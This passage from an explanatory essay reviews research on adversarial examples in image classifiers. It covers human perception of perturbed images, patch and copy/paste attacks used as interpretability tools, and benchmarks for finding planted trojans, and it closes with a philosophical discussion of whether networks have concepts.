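| Fooling images, "What is this?", 48 labels | 2.1% | 10.0% | 90% |
| Fooling images like television static, find the one of eight that fits a label | 12.5% | 29.0% | 81% |
| Changed digits, nine other digits to choose from | 11.1% | 16.0% | 89% |
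| Photographs with a noisy patch, two labels | 50% | 73.5% | 87% |
| Rendered objects, two labels | 50% | 59.6% | 83% |

The last two columns differ so much because participants had to beat chance only slightly to count as agreeing with the network. With 48 images and 48 labels, random guessing produces one match on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches, and half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing under that rule. None of the 335 real participants in the two 48-label experiments matched the network on half of the images.

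The averages are still above chance in every row, so people can guess a network's label to some extent. It is less clear that they do so by recognising the object. People agreed with the network on one of the 48 fooling images that looks like a chain-link fence, but on 21 others agreement was at or below chance. On average, the network's label ranked only ninth or tenth among the labels people chose.

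### Harder alternatives

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were ruling out labels that obviously didn't fit. They ran five new experiments with 200 participants each. In the first, people saw ten of the fooling images and chose among four labels for each. When the wrong labels were random, participants chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. This fell to 28.5% when the wrong labels also fitted the picture, while guessing would give 25%. For example, one image that the network classified as a volcano contains a fluorescent orange curve, and the wrong labels that fitted it were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

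The choice of images mattered as much as the choice of labels. For the same ten classes, people agreed with the network well above chance on the fooling images that other people had judged most like the class, but below chance on those judged least like it. The network was equally confident about both sets. Dujmović and colleagues take this as evidence that poor eyesight does not explain the disagreement, since the same algorithm made both sets.

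Their fourth experiment came closest to an ordinary attack. They started from random pixels and followed the gradient until a standard ImageNet network assigned some class more than 99% confidence. Participants saw three of these images next to real photographs of one class and had to pick the image that the network put in that class. Overall, participants did no better than guessing, and they didn't do significantly better on any single image.

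Zhou and Firestone conjectured that people will tend to see the target class in visible noise that fools many networks. Dujmović and colleagues used 20 fooling images in their fifth experiment, each assigned to the same class by at least nine out of ten networks. People agreed with the networks more often than expected by chance when the alternative labels were random, but slightly less often than chance when the alternatives were competing labels.

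That counts against the conjecture, but the test was hard because the researchers had asked 20 other people what each image looked like and used their answers to choose the competing labels. Agreement looks high when the competing labels are random and low when they are chosen to suit the image. Neither kind of test measures how much an image resembles a real member of the class.

Zhou and Firestone don't claim that people mistake these images for objects. People can see that a cloud looks like a dog without believing it is one, but a classifier has to choose a label either way, and so did the participants. Zhou and Firestone also doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in the famous panda picture. Fooling images don't start from photographs, so people's guesses about their labels are weak evidence of how people respond to faint changes in a photograph of a dog.

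### A glimpse of a perturbed photograph

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested perturbed photographs on 38 people. They built each perturbation to fool ten ImageNet networks at once, after adding a layer to the front of each network that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does. Each photograph appeared for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by high-contrast random patterns. The participant then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog", to classify the photograph.

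Each pixel value changed by up to 32 levels, which is enough for people to notice. As a control, the researchers flipped the same perturbation upside down before adding it. The flipped version was just as strong, but it changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images.

People made more mistakes with the real perturbation than with the flipped one. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, reanalysed the same data and put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. But the perturbation might only have hidden the details that distinguish a cat from a dog. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog task without a time limit, people still misclassified 13.5% of the perturbed pictures and 8.9% of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that hidden detail may explain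 part of the original effect.

Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem in another condition, where both answers were wrong. For example, people saw an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". Hiding parts of the aeroplane would give them no reason to prefer one animal to the other, but they still chose the target significantly more than half the time. The same happened when the choice was between spider and snake or between broccoli and cabbage. The bias was significant when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

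So the perturbation did bias people towards its target class, at least when they saw the image only briefly. The budget in this condition was even larger, at 40 levels (about 16% of the brightness range), which is five times the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

### Which omelette looks more like a cat?

To measure the effect of smaller perturbations, Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and instead showed people two versions of the same photograph side by side, asking which looked more like a given class. Both versions contain the same visible object, so the object can't determine the answer. The perturbations, with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels, fooled a group of six standard networks.

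Chance was 50% in all three main experiments. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals for how often people chose the picture the networks favoured, averaged over the four budgets.

- In the first, 389 people compared a photograph perturbed towards its own class with one perturbed away from it. They chose the predicted picture 53% to 55% of the time. The perturbation might simply have sharpened one picture and blurred the other.
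- In the second, 396 people compared a photograph perturbed towards another class with a control that used the mirror image of the same perturbation. The result was 55% to 57%. The real perturbation distorted the picture more noticeably than its mirror image, although a further test suggested that people weren't choosing by distortion.
- In the third, 389 people compared two versions of a photograph perturbed towards different classes, such as "cat" and "truck". The result was again 55% to 57%.

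The third experiment is the most convincing because people's answers about the same two pictures depended on the question. They tended to choose one picture when asked which looked more like a cat, and the other when asked which looked more like a truck. A difference in sharpness or overall distortion can't explain that. However, the questions were strange, because the photograph might show something else, such as an omelette.

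This experiment is also the closest of these to perturbing an image of a dog towards the class "sports car". The four pairs of target classes were sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, and elephant and clock, and people showed a reliable bias for every pair. The effect on people therefore isn't limited to classes that already look alike.

But the effect is very weak. At a budget of 2 levels, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time in the third experiment, while a network that hadn't been used to make the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. If people followed the perturbation whenever it affected them and otherwise guessed, it would have affected only one choice in 25. When people classified a single perturbed picture, they made few errors even at 16 levels. They were slightly biased towards the target class but didn't see it in the pictures.

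A budget of 2 levels is as small as the ones that fool standard networks. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) describes 3 levels as a common limit at which the noise is virtually imperceptible. However, these perturbations were unusual for their size because each had to fool six networks together and keep working when the picture was rotated, resized or shifted. Both requirements favour patterns that many networks share, much as averaging over 270 networks did for Menn and colleagues. A perturbation like Nakkiran's, which exploits a quirk of one network, would probably have no effect on people, but the experiment didn't include any of that kind.

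People may be responding partly to faint outlines. In a further experiment, 396 people compared perturbations, all at 16 levels, from vision transformers and from convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. They clearly preferred the transformers' perturbations, which contained more edges. Their preferences were weakly correlated with the difference in edge strength, at 0.16.

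### Robust networks and visible changes

The perturbations that affect people most come from robust networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed perturbed photographs to 119 people for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. With an $L_2$ budget of 30, people chose the target 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Perturbations from a standard network did not make people more likely to choose the target.

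Blending in part of a real photograph of the target class, up to the same budget, didn't work either. Changes made using the robust network evidently suggest a cat far more efficiently than a faint copy of a cat does. The starting picture mattered little, since people chose the target 55% of the time for photographs collected from the internet and social media, and 70% for random noise. In the untargeted version, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal, and longer viewing, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference.

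Here people do report the target class, even though the true class is also an option. But the changes are much larger than the ones that fool a standard network. On these images, a budget of 30 corresponds to a typical change of about 20 levels per value. Gaziv and colleagues call their budget low because random noise of that size doesn't stop people from recognising objects, and because two ordinary ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart.

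When a change is this visible, people may not be making a mistake. A picture with a cat's eyes and whiskers painted onto it may be partly a picture of a cat. Bartoldson and colleagues had the same difficulty when they showed attacked CIFAR-10 pictures to people. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid because three of its members and GPT-4 couldn't reliably identify the original class. Some of these were unclear, and others appeared to show an object of the wrong class.

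The standard network's perturbations failed in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, but this doesn't contradict the slight bias that Veerabadran and colleagues found. Choosing among nine animals is a less sensitive test than comparing two versions of one picture, and a perturbation made with one network may not contain what six networks share. The failure does mean that the clear effect depends on robust training. Because all nine categories were animals, the experiment didn't directly test whether people can see a car in a dog.

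Robust networks can also help people recognise what a photograph shows. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), in *L-WISE*, perturbed animal photographs towards their true class and showed them to 62 people for 17 milliseconds each. People chose from 16 animals, and their accuracy rose from 75% for the original photographs to 84% at an $L_2$ budget of 20. Three standard ways of improving contrast and lighting changed the pictures more but had no significant effect on accuracy.

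People could also learn from these perturbations. Talbot and colleagues taught beginners to tell four species of moth apart, gradually reducing the perturbations to zero during training. When tested on ordinary photographs, these learners were right 58% of the time, compared with 47% for people who had trained only on ordinary photographs. Guessing would give 25%. For one species, the perturbation had enlarged the spots on the wings. The experiment resembles the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, except that the labels were true and the learners could see the moths. The robust network's perturbations must have drawn attention to features that real moths of each species have.

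### Where robust networks and people disagree

All this suggests that robust networks and people use some of the same features but can place the boundary between classes differently. Researchers have looked for these differences using generated pictures instead of perturbed photographs. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes digits generated on the boundary between two of a network's classes, such as 3 and 5. In 123,000 trials with 246 people, the answers varied greatly from person to person.

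In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched an image generator's output for pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, such as one that might be "golden retriever" to one network and "race car" to the other. Sixty people chose between the two labels, with ten judging each of the 1,008 pictures. Each of the four networks agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to target it. A person's choice matched the majority answer of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

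The design partly forces this result. The two networks always disagree, so every human answer matches exactly one of them, and the average over all four networks has to be about 50%. One network could still have matched people much better than the others, but none did.

The fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. Their answers matched those of individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants' answers matched one another's 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these networks matched people no better than the less robust ones. Many of the pictures have perturbations much larger than the small budgets used in adversarial training allow.

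## Can targeted attacks show what a network associates with a class?

A network can classify a picture differently from a person because it uses features that the person ignores as evidence for a class. For example, a classifier might count wheels, glossy red paint or a stretch of road towards "sports car". Wheels are part of every car, red paint is common on sports cars, and a road tends to be in the same photograph. A network could learn any of these from its training pictures, and we couldn't tell which from its accuracy on similar pictures.

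A successful attack shows only that a particular change raised the score of one class. It becomes evidence of an association when someone can name a property of the change and correctly predict how other photographs with that property will score. Suppose an attack towards "sports car" adds glossy red curves to a photograph of a dog. If the network also gives higher sports-car scores to photographs of red postboxes, that is evidence that it associates those features with sports cars. Otherwise, the curves were probably incidental.

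Imperceptible pixel changes usually look like static. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) argue in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* that such changes therefore rarely lead to a general insight about the network. Two other kinds of attack make visible changes.

### Patches that cover 2% of the picture

In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, by changing only the pixels in a small square away from the main object. They let those pixels change as much as necessary. The square was 42 pixels wide in an image 299 pixels wide, and covered about 2% of its area.

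When a patch was made for one photograph and one position, moving it by a single pixel brought back the original label. The researchers therefore trained patches for 14 target classes on 100 photographs, choosing a new photograph and position at random for each step. On 100 other photographs, patches with valid pixel values made the target the top class 74.1% of the time, but with at least 90% confidence only 28.3% of the time.

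Many of these patches contain the fur, eyes or overall shape of their target, and some look like small pictures of it. The "baseball" patch worked on more than 90% of photographs for most source classes, while the "volcano" patch usually worked on fewer than 20%. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a baseball is recognisable from local detail and a volcano only from its overall structure. If so, a patch attack could find a network's response to a wheel but might miss its response to a car's outline or to a road that spans the picture.

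When a patch that looks like a tiny baseball makes a network label a picture "baseball", the visible resemblance may not be the cause. Casper and colleagues pasted equally small real photographs of the target class into other photographs, and a ResNet50 network's average confidence in the target was only 0.24%. An effective patch must contain something that influences the network much more than a faithful small picture does.

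The error is also hard to trace back to the patch. Karmon and colleagues used gradient steps to restore the original label and recorded which pixels changed. Many of the changes were outside the patch, and in some cases the steps left the patch mostly unchanged.

### Drawing the change with an image generator

Casper and colleagues wanted changes that a person could describe and that would work on many photographs. They took the idea from the ringlet butterfly, whose eyespots startle predators against many backgrounds. To make something similar for a classifier, they used BigGAN, an image generator that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture.

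The attack leaves the generator's weights alone and changes the values in one of its middle layers. The later layers turn those values into pixels. This restricts the search to pictures the generator can draw, which usually contain surfaces and objects rather than static. If $\delta$ is the change to the middle layer and $t$ the target class, the attack solves

$$\min_\delta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,s,l}\left[L(\theta,\,A(x,\delta,s,l),\,t)+R(A(x,\delta,s,l))\right]$$

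Here $A$ draws the patch, alters it with a random transformation $s$, such as a blur or rotation, and inserts it into a random photograph $x$ at a random location $l$. The first term is the usual loss for the target class, and $R$ penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. The attack averages over photographs, transformations and locations, so the patch can't depend on a detail of any one photograph. The patch covered a sixteenth of the image, about three times the share covered by a LaVAN patch.

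The search might simply produce a picture of the target class, and an investigator learns little from a picture of a sports car that a network classifies as a sports car. The researchers therefore added optional penalties that "disguise" the patch by favoring patches that look realistic and resemble some definite class other than the target.

They compared seven versions of the method, making 250 disguised patches with each and testing every patch on 100 photographs. The version that adjusted pixels directly, without the generator or the disguise penalties, was the weakest attack. They also printed the ten best of another 100 patches and photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana and a backpack. The network's confidence in the target class averaged 31%, with a standard deviation of 32 points, so the patches often still worked after being printed and photographed.

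Even a patch that works this widely can mislead an investigator. It might show coloured balls but work because of a fine pattern on their surface that nobody notices.

### Pasting in a real object

A copy/paste attack tests this. The investigator looks at several patches, names what they have in common, finds an ordinary picture of something similar and pastes it into new photographs. An ordinary picture wouldn't contain a fine pattern that only the attack produced.

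The patches that changed a network's classification from "bee" to "fly" contained coloured circles, so Casper and colleagues pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly". After seeing the patches that changed "Indian elephant" to "African elephant", they tried pasting in a blue object, which also worked. They tried up to ten natural objects for most pairs of classes. For each attack, they show the six photographs out of 50 on which it worked best, so these examples don't show its typical strength.

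The traffic light also might not raise the "fly" score in every picture. Pictures generated from scratch to maximise that score contained little that resembled a traffic light. The association seems to depend on the bee, which already shares most of its features with a fly. Similarly, something that changes a network's label for dog photographs to "sports car" might have no effect on photographs of teapots.

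Casper, Li and colleagues automated the search in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). For each pair of classes, their program makes ten patches with the generator, then searches 265,457 natural pictures for the 300 that the network represents most like the patches. It pastes each of the 300 into 50 photographs of the source class and keeps the ten that most raise the network's confidence in the target class.

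For similar classes, the program found associations that are easy to describe. Pasting a cat into photographs of photocopiers changed the network's label to "printer", and pasting in a young child changed "bicycle built for two" to "tricycle". The network may have learned the second association from its training photographs, since children often ride tricycles. A less obvious result was that pasting in red and orange cars changed the label to "fiddler crab".

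Across 5,000 pairs of similar classes, 6.9% of the selected pictures made the network classify at least half of the source photographs as the target. In a control that pasted in pieces cut from photographs of the target, 10.4% of the pieces did so. The natural objects were therefore not much less effective than real pieces of the target, but neither worked often.

The results for unrelated classes were much weaker. The researchers paired ten kinds of clothing with ten traffic-related targets, such as "sports car". The generated patches usually made the network classify more than half of the photographs as the target, but only one of the 1,000 natural pictures did so. About 54% of the natural pictures had this effect on at least one photograph.

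An attacker can therefore move a picture of a trench coat to an unrelated class like "sports car" fairly reliably, even when no everyday object does the same. But the program also discarded every natural picture if the target was among the network's ten highest-scoring classes. That probably removed pictures of wheels and bonnets, the objects most likely to count towards "sports car". The experiment tested for unexpected associations and provides little evidence about ordinary ones.

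### Finding an association that someone planted

With an ordinary network, nobody has a list of its associations to check a tool against. Casper and colleagues got round this by planting some. They briefly retrained a ResNet50 on pictures with altered labels, which gave it 12 trojans, a trojan being a planted link between a trigger and a wrong class. There were three kinds:

- Four triggers were small pictures inserted into a photograph. For example, a smiley emoji moved any photograph to "bullfrog". These worked 92% to 98% of the time.
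- Four were styles applied to the whole image, such as a jaguar pattern. These worked 82% to 100% of the time.
- Four were objects that already appeared in the photographs. The researchers relabelled training pictures that contained a fork as "cicada", for instance. These worked only 31% to 43% of the time.

They then used nine tools to generate pictures meant to reveal each trigger, and asked people to pick the trigger from eight options. A separate group of 100 people judged each tool's pictures, and a tenth group saw the pictures from all nine. With the best single tool, people picked the right trigger 49% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The generator-based attacks and the automated copy/paste search were among the best tools, while three of the others showed no convincing success. No tool reliably revealed the styles. The group that saw all nine sets of pictures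 did best, but not by a statistically significant margin.

The researchers also tested 16 tools that mark the parts of a picture that most affect the output. These tools had an easier task, because they received photographs that already contained the trigger. Only one of them, occlusion, consistently beat a simple edge detector. Occlusion covers parts of the picture and measures how the score changes.

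A competition on the same benchmark followed, which Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) describe in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. One entry, an improved generator-based attack, beat the 49% record. Five teams also tried to identify four secret objects, using any method they liked:

| Secret trigger | Planted class | How often the trigger worked | Teams that found it | Wrong guesses |
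|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | lawn mower | 24.2% | 5 of 5 | – |
| Carrot | drum | 32.2% | 3 of 5 | barrel, basket |
| Chair | coho salmon | 17.6% | 4 of 5 | white dog |
| Potted plant | punching bag | 40.0% | 3 of 5 | boxing gloves, Christmas tree |

Fifteen of the 20 guesses were right, and even the chair, which worked less than a fifth of the time, was usually found. Some of the wrong guesses may not be failures of the tools, because a tool scores zero if it finds a real association instead of the planted one. Boxing gloves probably count towards "punching bag" in an ordinary network, and a barrel looks like a drum.

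The two teams that found all four objects compared the altered network with an ordinary one and looked for differences. Investigators normally can't do this. Someone who wants to know what an ordinary network associates with "sports car" has no copy of it without those associations. Planted associations also tend to be unusually strong, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, so natural ones may be harder to find.

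Many competitions set an easier task. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) lists several since 2020 in which teams had to detect or remove trojans. A team can do either without knowing what the trigger is.

A newer benchmark has more models but no adversarial attacks. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) describes 130 models built to depend on a chosen attribute, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores when there is no beach. To find the attribute, a language model proposes one, generates pictures with and without it, and checks whether the scores differ as predicted. If they don't, it revises the proposal and repeats the test, usually stopping after two to four rounds.

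Another language model compared the resulting descriptions with the truth. For strong dependencies, it preferred them to those of three simpler methods about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. In tests on five models that needed two attributes at once, such as a wooden bench on a beach, the agent found both in 80% of cases. In tests on five models for which either attribute was enough, it found both in only 20%, probably because it stopped after finding the first. Stopping early is probably also a problem for "sports car", since a network could respond to wheels or to paint, and an investigator who had confirmed one might not look for the other.

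Each of the 130 models combines an existing object detector with a second model that lowers the score when the attribute is missing, so the dependency is built in rather than learned. The benchmark therefore tests whether the agent can describe a model's behaviour, but not whether it can work out which dependencies a network learned in training. On networks with no planted attribute, the agent reported that CLIP recognises teachers partly by classroom backgrounds and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

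### A readable picture can be wrong

A generator makes an attack easier to interpret by excluding most of the images that would fool the network. But it may also exclude what the network uses. A sensible-looking feature, such as a wheel, could appear because the generator is good at drawing wheels rather than because the network uses them.

Tagade and Rumbelow raised this concern in their entry to the 2024 competition. They used as few restrictions as they could, accepting that the results would be harder to recognise, and identified three of the four secret objects. Useful results therefore don't always depend on a strong prior (a built-in preference for certain kinds of picture).

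Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed how misleading generated pictures can be. They studied feature visualisations, which are pictures optimised to activate one unit of a network as strongly as possible. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that distinguished photographs from generated pictures with 99.49% accuracy. The unit for "feather" still worked as before on photographs, but for generated pictures the circuit connected it to a unit for doughnuts, so its visualisation showed a doughnut. They could also make units display the Mona Lisa. When they altered every visualisation in the last layer, accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

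Geirhos and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in an unaltered network, which processed visualisations largely along different paths from photographs. If a visualisation of "cat" showed how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do.

Researchers can test the interpretation on photographs. In the sabotaged network, the picture suggests that the feather unit responds to doughnuts, but a few photographs of doughnuts would show that it doesn't. A copy/paste test is nearly as good, although an image of a bee with a traffic light pasted over it is not quite a natural photograph.

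Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) ran such a test on a large scale in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. They used a robust ImageNet network to generate pictures of the different patterns that contribute to each class's score. For "hummingbird", one picture showed a bird feeder and no bird. People examined the pictures for all 1,000 classes and identified 322 features, across 233 classes, that were not part of the object.

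The researchers then searched 9 million photographs for ones that contained the feature but not the object. The robust network labelled feeders without hummingbirds "hummingbird", even when there were bees on them and "bee" was also a class. It labelled graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus plants "koala". Three standard networks made the same mistakes on the examples shown, so the associations didn't come from the robust network's readable gradients.

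For a wider test, the researchers collected 75 photographs for each of 100 features. They measured how often a network gives a higher class probability to a real member of the class than to a photograph with only the feature. A network that ignored the feature would score close to 100%, and guessing would score 50%. The robust network scored 63%. Standard networks trained only on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes scored about 80% to 88%. Networks trained on a larger version of ImageNet and then on the usual classes scored up to about 92%, and one trained only on the larger version, which has a separate class for bird feeders, scored about 94%. The scores don't measure how often a typical feeder gets the label "hummingbird", because the researchers kept only photographs that at least two of four networks had misclassified.

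Tests on photographs can therefore reject a false interpretation and confirm a true one, but they can't reveal an association that no generated picture suggested. If a generator can't express a style, for example, nobody will think to test that style, which may be one reason the style trojans were so hard to find.

### Testing whether red paint counts

Suppose that patches made to move dogs to "sports car" keep showing glossy red curves. An investigator could test whether glossy red paint counts towards the class as follows:

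- Predict the effect on unaltered photographs that played no part in the attack. Postboxes and red enamel pans should get higher sports-car scores than similar objects that are blue or matt.
- Insert and remove the feature. Pasting a glossy red panel into dog photographs should raise the sports-car score more than pasting a dull grey panel of the same size in the same place. Repainting real sports cars in dull grey should lower it.
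- Compare the result with an unrelated target. If the red panel raises the score for "teapot" just as much, it isn't specific to sports cars.
- Repeat the tests on a network retrained from new random starting weights. An association that disappears was a quirk of the first network.

The grey panel matters because any panel hides part of the dog. If the red panel raises the sports-car score by 4 points relative to the dog score, and the grey one raises it by 3, only 1 point comes from the colour and gloss. A control of this kind would make the copy/paste results for bees more convincing.

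When a feature is difficult to remove from a photograph, researchers can sometimes remove its contribution inside the network instead. Neuhaus and colleagues subtracted the parts of the class scores that came from the features they had identified. This raised the robust network's score on their test from 63% to 76% and lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs by only 0.6 percentage points.

An attack could also test whether a feature is necessary for the network's answer. In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) propose training a simple detector for a property, such as "octagonal", on a network's internal values. The attack then looks for a small perturbation that breaks a rule, for example by making the detector miss the octagon while the network still outputs "stop sign". If an attack could easily make a wheel detector miss the wheels while the network still output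 "sports car", that output wouldn't depend much on whatever the detector measures. The paper includes no experiments, and the detector may be easier to fool than the network.

Retrained copies may still share an association that comes from the photographs, as seems to have happened with the bird feeders. To check this for red paint, the investigator could recolour the sports cars in the training set and retrain the network. If the new network no longer responds to red paint, the association came from the photographs.

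## Does the network have a concept of a sports car?

Wheels, gloss and a stretch of road may all raise a network's sports-car score, and people use such clues too. A concept is more than a set of clues. It is what lets a person or a system sort things into a kind and reason about that kind, and whether networks have concepts is disputed. The flip from dog to sports car suggests a short argument that they don't:

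1. Anyone who has the concept of a sports car withholds it from obvious non-cases.
2. The network confidently applies "sports car" to an obvious non-case, a photograph of a dog with changes too small to see.
3. So the network doesn't have the concept.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but there are good objections to both of them.

### Illusions and slips

People sometimes misapply concepts they have. Two lines of equal length look unequal if one ends in arrowheads and the other in arrow tails. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, but we don't conclude that this person lacks the concept of length. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) emphasised in *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* that perturbations made for networks also affect people slightly. The premise that a system lacks any concept it misapplies is therefore false as it stands.

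Linguists and psychologists distinguish what someone knows (competence) from how they use it on a given occasion (performance). A tired accountant who adds up a column wrongly still knows how to add. The flip could be a similar performance error, but only if part of the network still represents the dog. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's experiment provides some evidence that it does, since linear probes on most layers still indicated the source class during an attack. *Analysing Adversarial Attacks with Linear Probing* reports a similar result for simple concepts such as colour. The attacks changed the probes' readings only in the later layers, so a disagreement between early and late probes could reveal an attack.

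Someone who has measured the lines in an optical illusion stops believing that they are unequal. An ordinary classifier can't compare its early layers with its late ones, so the information about the dog in the early layers has no effect on the answer. It is doubtful that a system knows information it never uses.

An attacker can compute the network's gradient but not a person's, so perturbations made for other networks are a fairer way to compare the two. When Veerabadran and colleagues used very faint perturbations of this kind, people made the predicted choice barely more often than chance, while a network that wasn't used to make them usually did. The tested network resembles the attacked ones more than a brain does, which may explain part of this gap.

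The first premise is plausible if we restrict it to ordinary conditions. But then the flip no longer counts against the network, because damaging perturbations almost never occur by chance.

Boge (2024) argues in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* that this mistake is too strange to excuse. Suppose a police officer lets a fugitive through a checkpoint because the fugitive is wearing a little make-up. Boge thinks it would be contrived to say the officer has unusual concepts, and more natural to suspect that something is wrong with the officer.

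This comparison assumes that the change is small to the observer. The perturbation is small at each pixel, but in the linear example in the first section it moved the log-odds by almost 12. Many birds have four kinds of colour receptor and can see strong contrasts in plumage that looks plain to people. Two birds that look identical to a person could therefore look very different to another bird, and neither observer would be wrong. But extra sensitivity can't fully explain why the network's label changes. A bird that notices an unfamiliar colour in another bird's feathers still sees a bird, whereas the network no longer labels the image as a dog even though the dog is plainly visible.

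### When is the answer a mistake?

The second premise is that the network applied "sports car" to the dog. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, question this kind of description. Their example is a network trained on two piles of photographs, one with stop signs and one without, to flash a light when it is shown a stop sign. From the training we know only that the light responds to some structural property, S, that most pictures in the first pile have and most in the second lack. S is probably a relation among so many pixel values that nobody could grasp it. Two networks trained on the same piles can classify new pictures slightly differently, so they must be responding to different properties.

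A perturbation shows that a picture can have property S without showing a stop sign. The flash is then a misclassification only if it means "stop sign", and is correct if it means "this picture has property S".

The same two readings apply to the argument about sports cars. If the output means S, the second premise is false, because the network never applied the concept of a sports car to anything. The network would then have at most a concept of S. If the output means "sports car", the premise is true, but then the network's outputs are about sports cars, which is part of what the argument was supposed to rule out.

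But a network can give a wrong answer without having a concept. A smoke alarm set off by burnt toast gives a false alarm, and it has no concept of smoke. The alarm is wrong by the standard of the people who installed it, and the network's answer could be wrong in the same way.

Cappelen and Dever discuss S in reply to the idea that engineers could stop asking what outputs mean and treat them as reliable evidence. They doubt the outputs are reliable enough, because S and stop signs may occur together only by coincidence in the training pictures. This is too pessimistic for image classifiers, which are very accurate on new photographs. A new network can also learn to recognise real photographs from perturbations alone. S must therefore occur with the class in new photographs too, unless someone has altered them to separate the two.

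### A sports car, or a suitably perturbed dog?

Both sports cars and suitably perturbed dogs produce the output "sports car", so we need a reason to think it means "sports car" rather than "sports car or suitably perturbed dog". If it means the latter, the output is correct for the dog. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and it arises for any theory on which a state gets its meaning from its causes.

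The network's training history doesn't settle whether the flip to "sports car" is a mistake. On one view, the output means whatever training shaped it to respond to, and the flip is a mistake because the training set contained sports cars and no perturbed dogs. But the sports-car photographs in that set also had property S, so the history is also consistent with the output meaning property S.

Cappelen and Dever offer a way around this problem, because they hold that content depends on facts outside the system and can't be found in its internal computations. For a network that rates credit risk, they adapt Saul Kripke's theory of names, on which a name refers to whatever is at the start of the chain of uses that passed it on. For an image classifier, such a chain would run back through the training labels to the people who labelled the photographs, and who meant sports cars rather than S.

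The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues shows that these two versions of the historical answer can disagree. In the fixed-target set, every picture labelled "automobile" showed an aeroplane. If content depends on what the training pictures showed, the new network's output "automobile" means "aeroplane", and the network is wrong whenever it gives that label to a real car. If content depends on the chain of labels, the output means "automobile", because the perturbations came from a first network trained on people's labels. The researchers counted "automobile" as the correct answer for real cars, which fits the second version better.

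Adversarial training adds perturbed images of dogs, labelled "dog", to the network's training history. This is a good reason to exclude such images from the meaning of "sports car", but only if their perturbations are within the budget used in training.

A second answer is that the output means whatever reliably produces it in the network as it is now, including perturbed dogs. Then the network can never be wrong, because anything that makes it answer "sports car" is part of what the answer means. This theory would also give meanings to things that plainly have none. Salvatore and colleagues found noise images that CLIP matches strongly with a nonsense string of letters, and the string would then stand for those images.

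In a more careful version of the theory, the output means only "sports car" if perturbed dogs produce it only because sports cars do, and sports cars would produce it even if perturbed dogs didn't. Adversarial training supports the second condition, since it removes much of the response to small perturbations and keeps most of the response to real objects. Whether the first holds depends on the perturbation. If the perturbation contains a pattern that the network learned from real cars, its effect does depend on the response to cars. But an adversarial bug like Nakkiran's may have nothing to do with cars, and then the theory can't exclude the perturbed dog from what the output means.

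On a third answer, the output means what people use it for. Suppose a car park charges sports cars extra and relies on the network to spot them. If the car park charged for a dog, the staff would refund the money and call a technician, because they would treat the output as a mistake. Cappelen and Dever suggest a related standard, which is to judge a theory of content by how much knowledge it lets an interpreter gain. Reading the output as "sports car" makes it usually informative though occasionally false, whereas reading it as S makes it always true but almost useless to the interpreter.

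The network's use best explains why everyone calls the flip an error. But then the output's meaning depends on how the car park uses it. If a laboratory used the same network to detect perturbed dogs, the same output would mean something else. An answer based on use therefore does little to show that the network has a concept of its own.

### Grue emeralds

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) connects adversarial examples with a puzzle about scientific reasoning. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before some future time $t$ or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence fits "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, but nobody expects emeralds to be blue after $t$.

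"Sports car or suitably perturbed dog" resembles grue, because it fits the ordinary training photographs as well as "sports car" does. Goodman showed that whether such a concept seems like a contrived combination of two things depends on which concepts one starts with. If one starts with grue and "bleen", which means blue before $t$ or green after it, then green is the contrived combination, because it means grue before $t$ and bleen afterwards. Goodman concluded that the only reason to prefer green is that people already use it.

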